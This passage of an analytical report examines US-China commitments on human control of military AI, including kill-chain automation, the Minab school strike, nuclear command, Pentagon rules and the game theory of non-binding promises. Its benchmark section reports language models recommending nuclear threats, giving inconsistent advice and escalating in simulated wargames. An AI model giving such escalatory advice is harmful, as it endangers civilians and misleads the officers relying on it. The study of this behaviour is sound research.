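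JURIST reported that in Geneva the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. When Bessent announced the Shenzhen promise on 20 November, American diplomats were still resisting talks on binding rules for weapons that act without a human. The two positions are formally consistent, because the promise is voluntary and the United States says that is what it wants. But the timing suggests that the administration would rather announce a commitment to human control than let others hold it to one.

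China's position is less clear. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". In a working paper for the CCW, China (2025) called for keeping the consensus rule and balancing legitimate military needs against humanitarian concerns. It has also described the weapons it would ban very narrowly, in a 2018 paper that listed features few generals would want, such as being impossible to stop once started and evolving without human direction. Reports from Geneva do not name China among the main opponents in November, but it had no need to object because Russia and the United States were already doing so.

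Some observers want willing countries to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Campaigners took this route with landmines in 1997 and got a ban that most countries have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

### Resolutions, experts and deadlines at the United Nations

In 2024 the two powers were still supporting each other's resolutions. In March the General Assembly adopted an American text on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese text on helping poorer countries build their own AI skills, and the United States co-sponsored it. Both resolutions explicitly excluded military uses.

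The votes on military subjects went differently. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records that China abstained in 2023 on a resolution that mainly asked for governments' views. The United States voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that in 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on the same subject, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. The 2025 text went further by calling on the CCW's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". But the United States also voted against that year's resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange informal conversations.

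The 2025 nuclear resolution got the least support of the three. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including any that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although they had already promised to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. The UN's summary lists the nine opponents but not the 44 countries that abstained, so it shows only that China did not vote against it.

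Civil AI has become contentious too. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a Global Dialogue, where governments could discuss AI, and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who would assess the evidence on AI without recommending policies. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach. In November a committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in civil AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), published by EconoTimes, reports 47 abstentions, citing the UN, while *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), published by the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reports 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

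UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, calling for a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). He had also wanted a binding deal on autonomous weapons in 2026, but the Geneva talks had just put the question off to 2028. He leaves office at the end of the year, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted, so someone else will have to pursue the new deadline.

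### China's own initiatives

China has meanwhile been building its own institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi presented in October 2023, called for AI to stay under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to cut off other countries, an obvious reference to American export controls. In July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Xi promoted the proposal at a summit of Pacific countries that autumn.

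These proposals aren't binding either, and they serve Chinese interests fairly directly. China feels shut out of the market for advanced chips, so it gains from a principle that no country should be shut out, and poorer countries that want cheap AI have good reason to agree. China has made the same case in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a bulletin in the Chinese business daily 第一财经, reports that the committee passed a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology at the end of October. The resolution, China's fourth of this kind since 2021, urges governments to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their international obligations.

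China has offered principles on military AI more readily than limits. In 2021 its arms control ambassador, Li Song, told the CCW's members that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. He also said that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". That position was easy for China to take, because this was largely what it feared the United States would do at the time.

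### Why they sign and why they don't

A simple explanation for this record is that each power signs texts it drafted or can sign without giving anything up. Another is that each does not endorse texts that might limit forces it plans to build.

Whether both countries join a text depends a good deal on how much it requires of them. They both joined six of the table's 17 entries: Bletchley, New Delhi, The Hague, the two resolutions of 2024 and the Geneva mandate. They accepted no limit on a particular model, weapon or use in any of the six, and agreed only to study something, share something or keep talking. But undemanding texts have not always won both countries' support. The Paris statement of 2025 would have required almost nothing of the United States, and the scientific panel can only write reports. The explanation also risks being circular, because a text can seem undemanding simply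 because a government signed it.

Military plans are a better explanation where the subject is weapons. China refused nuclear wording that covered the systems informing a decision, but accepted wording that covered only the decision. The United States had endorsed the broader wording in Seoul, but it voted against the UN resolution, which covered the whole command system. Both governments are modernising these systems, and both seem more willing to promise that a person will give the final order than to accept rules about the systems that person relies on. The American vote may have had other causes, such as the resolution's reference to the "total elimination of nuclear weapons", which nuclear powers seldom welcome.

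Neither explanation accounts for the change in the American position between 2023 and 2025. The Pentagon was also buying large numbers of autonomous drones under Biden, and his administration still voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons. Trump's officials object to international bodies governing AI at all, as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025. This would explain why the United States now turns down even harmless texts from the UN and from European hosts, while Trump's own cabinet announces promises he has made to Xi in person.

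China's refusals have been more selective, and it has often abstained or asked for more time instead of refusing outright. If Trump's successor returned to Biden's approach, the United States might sign most of the summit texts again, but China's reluctance about autonomous weapons began well before Trump's return and would probably outlast him. A diplomat who wanted to turn the Shenzhen promise into a multilateral text would therefore have to persuade Washington to accept the forum and Beijing to accept the content.

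## What human control means in a military system

An attack involves many decisions, and software can take over most of them while a person keeps the last one. Applying a promise of human control therefore requires knowing which decisions it covers, and how much time and what information the person has to make them.

### One strike, step by step

Armed forces call the sequence from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. AI can enter at every step.

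| Step | What AI can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals | Decide where to look and examine the raw images |
| Identify | Label an object as a launcher, a barracks or a bus | Check the label against other evidence |
| Rank | Put targets in order of importance and urgency | Change the order or strike targets off the list |
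| Choose a weapon | Match targets with aircraft and missiles, and estimate the damage | Pick a smaller weapon, another hour or no attack |
| Approve | Present a file with a recommendation | Approve, refuse or ask for more |
| Attack | Steer the weapon and find a target that has moved | Abort, if the link works and there is time |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Find out who was hit and correct the file |

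A human in the loop must be present at the fifth step, but the first four largely determine what that person sees. Suppose software labels a building as a barracks because of an old file, ranks it highly and proposes a missile. The officer who has to approve the attack sees a barracks, its coordinates and a suitable weapon, and is free to refuse but has no reason to.

Officers may also exercise less judgment when they have too many files to review, or when they must justify a refusal but not an approval. Suppose a list of 1,000 proposed targets contains 20 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 80 percent let four through, while tired reviewers who catch 20 percent let 16 through. A person approved every strike in both cases, so either military could truthfully say that it kept a human in the loop.

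### A thousand targets in a day

Maven, the decision-support system that US forces used against Iran, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). At that rate, a single reviewer working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each target. Twenty reviewers on duty at all times would have had about 29 minutes per target, but that would take about sixty people working eight-hour shifts. If each target needed three of those on duty to check it in turn, each reviewer would have had less than ten minutes for it.

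The actual staffing is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which of these figures is closest. The calculation may also understate how much checking each target received, because officers can do some of it before the day of the attack. They had been preparing targets in Iran for several years, and a fixed site may have had hours of attention before the war. But early work helps only if somebody keeps it up to date. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, some of the intelligence was several years old, and planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack.

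### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported that at least 175 people died, most of them children, while a UN mission later reported 157 deaths. The school had once been part of the military complex next to it.

By March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault for the strike and pointed to old targeting data as a possible cause. The New York Times (2026) reported that the investigators also examined whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the Americans had not checked the target with the Israeli military, their ally in the war.

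In July three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check it again for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review, who blamed the school strike on flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline mentions only AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

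Most of these accounts are compatible. An old file could have gone into the system, the system could have proposed the site and flagged the file's age, and a reduced staff could have dismissed the flag because they had so much else to do. The accounts differ mainly in how much they blame the software. If CNN's sources are right, the software produced a warning and its users overruled it. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the users had come to depend on the software for checks that analysts used to do.

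A person probably approved the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. If Petraeus is right, the strike would have satisfied all three versions of the promise that Bessent described after Shenzhen. The laws of war are stricter because they require attackers to take every feasible precaution. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to do so.

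The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that investigators had interviewed service members who took part in the strike. But the public does not know who approved the target, how long that person had to decide, what Maven displayed, or whether the warnings reached that person. The role of Claude, Anthropic's model, is also unclear. The New York Times reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, yet more than 120 days later the administration had not directly accepted blame.

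US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This may well help, because software is good at comparing a new photograph with an old file, but it also adds another automated system that staff have to trust.

### Why people defer to machines

Psychologists call people's tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. The aid had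 made its users less watchful, although both groups had the same instruments.

Horowitz and Kahn studied a task closer to a military decision in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants gave a first answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

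People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also mattered. The survey participants were members of the public, and a trained officer with lives at stake might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a short course on AI could make an officer more likely to trust it too much, and that armies should test their training before relying on it.

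A human in the loop can still approve a mistaken attack. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile aimed at the battery, and the battery's crew approved the shot. A British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide.

### From early warning to a nuclear launch

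Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. Its steps resemble those of the kill chain, but mistakes at the end are far harder to correct.

| Step | What AI can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Sort heat and radar signals into launches and false alarms | Ask whether the report makes sense |
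| Assessment | Combine sensors and predict who fired and where the missiles will land | Wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm it |
| Options | Draw up target plans and forecast the enemy's response | Add, change or reject options |
| Decision | Summarise the situation and recommend a course | Order nuclear use or refuse |
| Launch order | Send the order over whatever links survive | Check the codes and carry out the launch |
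| Flight | Guide the missile | Nothing, as nobody can recall a ballistic missile |

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than half that time. After detection and assessment, an American president might have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. The understanding that Biden and Xi reached in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

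The best-known case of human judgment in this sequence is an example of the first row. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, so the Lima understanding would not prevent a job like his from being automated.

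American legislators have proposed much the same limit as the presidents did. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft law from June that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

### How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

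Officers could use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write the summaries and options in the third and fourth rows. In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a large test of how such models might advise. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country that the model was advising, and put each resulting question five times to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. This produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model chose among three options: doing nothing forceful, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

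The models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. But the models recommended nuclear threats much more often. Threats and use together made up 8 percent of answers from ERNIE and 23 percent from GLM, both Chinese models. The developer's nationality therefore explains little. The country the model advised had a larger effect, with an average combined rate of 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States.

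Inconsistency may be a greater problem for a military staff than the average rate of nuclear recommendations. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that another run might give the opposite advice. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT and GLM. The rate did not change significantly for the other five models.

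The models could not ask for more information or negotiate, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so these results don't show whether the models are more dangerous than generals. When the researchers repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation cases. DeepSeek and the maker of GLM have since released newer models.

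Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models in charge of opposing states in a crisis that lasted many turns. According to Jensen and colleagues, the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models, and threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew. The rate of nuclear use was low in the benchmark, by contrast, possibly because a single question does not put a model under the pressure of having to answer an opponent's last threat.

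Earlier studies used weaker models. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably in wargames between invented countries. Lamparth and colleagues ran a US-China wargame without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive than national security experts. None of these studies tested software that either country is known to use for nuclear planning.

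### What American rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" and does not require a human in the loop. It allows autonomous weapons if three senior officials approve them before formal development and three approve them again before use in the field. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

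A Pentagon official nevertheless said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That may describe practice, but the directive also provides for autonomous weapons, which have nobody in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* found no reports that the United States has fielded fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no direct Pentagon denial.

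The directive's exclusions include cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed drones and systems that are not weapons. Software like Maven seems to belong to the last group, since it proposes targets but does not fire weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon would then have to review the part of the process where the error at Minab seems to have occurred.

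In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Under the current rules, humans initiate actions. According to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), an account of the same report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the new doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, because of the speed of future wars and rivals' progress. That would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

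On 5 June, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) required a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to use their judgment.

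The Senate committee's draft law would turn some of the directive's vague language into requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the military would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The proposed Pentagon budget would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that the Senate wants to do the testing.

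### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, writes that the dispute also arose because the company had questioned in February the reported use of Claude in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran.

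The administration began to cancel Anthropic's federal contracts and called the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. In a June memorandum, Trump then told agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict government use of its AI, but allowed waivers. The National Security Agency reportedly still used Anthropic's Mythos under a waiver.

The administration reasonably argues that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. But the law does not forbid fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" includes them, and Anthropic's contract was one of the few documents that would have kept a particular model out of them. If the administration never intended such a use, it would have lost little by accepting that limit. Its refusal suggests that it wants to keep the option, or at least that it will not let others rule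 it out.

It is also building an organisation to use such weapons on a large scale. On 30 November, ten days after Bessent announced the agreement with Xi, Pentagon officials set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should have its first working capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. "Unmanned" includes drones with remote pilots, so the command is compatible with human control. But an armed force that buys drones faster than it trains operators will be tempted to give each operator more drones to watch.

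### Chinese definitions and "intelligentised" war

In 2018 China narrowly defined the weapons it would ban as those that are lethal, act without human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning in ways that people do not expect. In 2022 it proposed banning systems with these features as "unacceptable" and allowing "acceptable" ones, which could be highly autonomous as long as people kept control and could suspend them at any time.

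The Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, counts as an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but it does not learn, so it lacks at least one of the five features in China's definition. China could therefore use many such weapons and still say that it opposes autonomous ones, while the United States could use them by approving them under its own procedure.

Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" war, in which AI plays the part that computer networks play in "informatised" war today. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military thinking, Elsa Kania quotes several officers who went further. One of them, Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College, expected battle to become too fast for the human brain and machines to take over most decisions.

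The Communist Party insists on absolute command of the army, which gives it good reason not to hand authority to software. It may, however, trust a machine it has programmed more than it trusts a junior officer. Articles by Chinese officers don't bind the military, and China has published no counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so comparisons of the two countries tend to set American rules beside Chinese officers' opinions.

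### The case for delegating, and the replies

Speed is the strongest military argument for letting machines decide. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying five metres above the waves until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 30. A crew that has to identify each target, then discuss and approve each shot, may lose the ship, particularly if ten missiles arrive together.

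The second argument is that an enemy that jams the radio link to a drone also cuts off the person who is supposed to approve its attack. Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without any link. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust course and strike after losing the signal. If a country insisted on approval at the last moment, its drones would stop working wherever jamming was heavy.

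Critics can accept the first argument and still limit its scope. It applies best to shooting down missiles, where the targets are objects and time is short. Strikes on most buildings are less urgent because buildings don't move, and at Minab the haste seems to have come from the size of the target list. And if each country delegates decisions to machines because it fears the other will, both get faster wars and neither gains an advantage, which is the security dilemma again.

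Commanders can partly solve the problem of jamming by approving a specific target, within a limited area and time, before the drone leaves. Directive 3000.09 takes this approach and requires a system that cannot stay within its limits to stop or ask an operator. But circumstances can change during the flight. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a particular group of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether the commander or the software chose those targets.

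Defenders of autonomy can reply that people also misidentify targets and that a machine does not get tired or frightened. A good system might indeed kill fewer civilians than a poor crew. That is a reason to test each system against the people it would replace, which the Pentagon could do while keeping a person responsible for the result.

### What "major military actions" may leave out

Because neither government has defined Bessent's phrase "major military actions", an armed force could exclude a good deal from it:

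- **Drone swarms.** Each drone may carry out only a small attack, even if hundreds of them together destroy an airfield.
- **Missile defence.** A government can call it a reaction, and the American directive already exempts some defensive systems from senior review if an operator supervises them.
- **Cyber operations.** An attack on a power grid may involve no soldiers and no explosion.
- **Jamming and surveillance.** An unarmed drone that shadows a warship too closely can start a crisis without attacking anything.
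- **Decision support.** Choosing which 1,000 places to put on a list is not an action in the ordinary sense, though it decides much of what follows.
- **Individual strikes in a war that people have already begun.** The decision to attack Iran was plainly a major one, but the strike on the school in Minab was only one of many.

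## How a promise that is not binding can change conduct

An armed force can exclude so much from "major military actions" that it has little need to break the promise. Even if the phrase were precise, a general who ignored the promise would break a rule only if his own government had made one. A political commitment can still affect what armed forces do, by changing either what each government expects of the other or the rules inside each country.

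### Why governments leave agreements informal

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes "hard" law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, can apply. Governments often prefer agreements that are weaker in one or more of these respects. The Shenzhen promise is weak in all three, since nobody has defined its main terms, neither president signed it, and no court or commission could settle a dispute over it.

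An informal agreement saves time and avoids a domestic political fight. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, while a president can make an informal promise quickly and in secret. John F. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly with a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. Informal terms are also easier to revise, which is useful when the most advanced AI systems change every few months. But they are just as easy to abandon, because a government usually has to give months of notice before leaving an arms treaty but can stop keeping an informal promise at any time.

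The legal scholars Guzman and Meyer also argue that states may sensibly choose weaker commitments because penalties between states, such as tariffs, tend to hurt the country that imposes them as well as the one that broke the rule. Harder law deters more violations, but each violation that still happens does more harm to the two sides combined. Some agreements need no penalties. Once everyone in a country drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right. An informal promise of human control would work well if, similarly, neither side gained by delegating to machines while the other did not. If each side did gain that way, the promise would work badly.

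### What talk can do in the two games

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it neither binds the sender nor leaves the sender worse off. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) judge such messages by two tests. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to act on it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender would want the listener to believe it only when it was true.

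In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a promise to hold back fails both tests. Even if China makes the promise and the United States believes it, the United States still does better by racing, so it races. China can predict this, so it races too. Farrell and Rabin note that people in experiments often cooperate in this game anyway, apparently because they like to return a favour. A defence ministry that plans for the worst probably has less freedom to do so.

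A promise can do more in the stag hunt, where a state will hold back if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too. If China's promise raises American confidence from 60 to 70 percent, holding back becomes the best American choice, even though the payoffs are the same. The promise is also self-committing, because if China expects American restraint, it gets a payoff of 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it.

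The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that a state planning to race would make the same promise. Such a state gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to believe the promise even though it plans to break it. The promise is therefore not self-signalling, and Aumann concluded that the listener learns nothing from it.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but still suspect that talk would "do a good deal" to get the hunters to hunt the stag. They point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, although that talk is not binding either. They also note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

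How much a promise should reassure Washington depends on how often a China that intends to race would decline to make it. Suppose Washington is 60 percent sure that China means to hold back, and that a China with that intention would certainly promise to. If a China intending to race would always promise too, the promise leaves Washington 60 percent sure. If it would promise only three times in four, because it finds lying risky or embarrassing, the promise raises Washington's confidence to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75), which is exactly 2/3. If Washington started at 40 percent, a China intending to race would have to decline two times in three for a promise to raise confidence to the same level. A promise can therefore be decisive when governments nearly trust each other, but it does much less when they don't.

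*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tested Aumann's objection in the laboratory by letting one player send a message to the other. Without messages, players made the risky cooperative move 35 percent of the time. When the sender wrote the message before choosing a move, players cooperated 94 percent of the time after a cooperative message. But when players knew that the sender had chosen a move first, the results were much like those without messages. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* tested three games and found that both talking and seeing the opponent's previous move improved the results. Which worked better depended on the game, in line with Farrell and Rabin's theory.

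Players in a laboratory risk far less than a navy does, but Charness's point about timing raises a doubt about the Shenzhen promise. Seven weeks before Bessent's interview, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported the plan for that command, which would be the US military's 12th combatant command. A Chinese planner might well conclude that the Americans had already decided how to fight and that the promise only described their decision in polite terms. An American who reads what Chinese officers write about "intelligentised" war could think the same of Beijing.

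Farrell and Rabin also help explain why such promises are vague. They describe a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which the sender wants to exaggerate, but only a little. Suppose a government's real restraint lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government would like its rival to think it 0.1 more restrained than it is, because it wants to look responsible without looking helpless. The rival cannot believe an exact figure, because the government would always inflate it. In the standard version of the model, where losses grow with the square of the error, the government can credibly convey at most whether the true value is below or above 0.3. A government at 0.2 has no reason to claim the upper range, because its rival would then put it at about 0.65, far more than it wants. If the government wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message is credible.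 "Humans should be involved" may be vague because it was said in a live interview, but a more exact claim might also have been harder to believe.

### Making a promise cost something

A signal is more informative if an insincere government would not send it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands by making a commitment they would later be punished for breaking, usually by people at home. They sink costs by paying in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was looking in the 1950s for a way to make American threats credible.

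Sinking costs can answer Aumann's objection in the stag hunt. If its rival believes its promise, a state that intends to race gains 1, because it gets 3 instead of 2. A state that intends to hold back gains 2, because it gets 4 instead of 2. So only the sincere state would give up 1.5 to win its rival's trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, the insincere state would give up more than the sincere one, because the rival's trust is worth 4 to a state that races and only 2 to one that holds back.

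Tying hands can change the prisoner's dilemma itself. If a state lost 3 by breaking its promise while its rival kept the same promise, racing alone would be worth 2 instead of 5. The game would become a stag hunt in which 50 percent confidence that the rival would keep the promise was enough to make keeping it worthwhile. A credible threat of sabotage would have the same effect. But both states must face the penalty, because if only the United States did, China would still do better by racing.

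For human control, the two signals might look like this:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | A law that no president can waive, with a report to Congress on every breach | A published order from the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces |
| **Sinking costs** | Enough trained reviewers for every target list, and weapons that will not fire without an operator's code | The same measures, in a form that Americans can observe |

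Neither president did much in Shenzhen to make the promise hard to break. Trump's government left it out of its written account, so Congress and the press have little to hold him to. American voters would probably be angrier about a lost warship than about a broken promise to Xi. Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission, faces no opposition party that could use a breach against him. His readout does not mention the promise either.

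In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either signal, though he found it puzzling that the logic does not always hold in practice. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) gives one reason why leaders might bluff. Mobilising an army costs money but also makes victory more likely if war comes, and bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. The measures in the table have the same weakness. Trained reviewers and jam-resistant radio links keep people in control, but they also make an army better at fighting, so a rival that sees the spending cannot be sure of the motive.

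### From a president's words to an officer's orders

A promise can affect a strike only if several people act on it. The president's staff must write it into a directive, or Congress must write it into law. Procurement officials then have to put it into contracts, and instructors have to teach it. American officers must refuse a plainly unlawful order, but an order that merely contradicts what Trump told Xi is lawful. An officer or a military lawyer can object to such an order effectively only if somebody has turned the promise into a rule.

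The United States had its strictest rule on AI in nuclear decisions in place three weeks before Biden met Xi in Lima. On 24 October 2024, the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum on AI with a companion framework of prohibited uses. The framework forbade agencies to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. No agency could get a waiver, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Breaking Defense (2024) called the ban a reaffirmation of longstanding policy. The Lima promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Biden promised Xi less than he had already ordered at home.

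The defence act for fiscal year 2025 became law on 23 December 2024, after Lima (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D ("Artificial Intelligence")*, 2024). In section 1638, Congress stated a policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected the section with the position that Biden and Xi had taken. But the House committee released the final text only three weeks after Lima, which left very little time to start a new provision. The advocacy group Encode also describes extensive work on the section with the armed services committees of both houses (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*). Lima therefore probably did not inspire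 the section, though it may have made it easier to pass.

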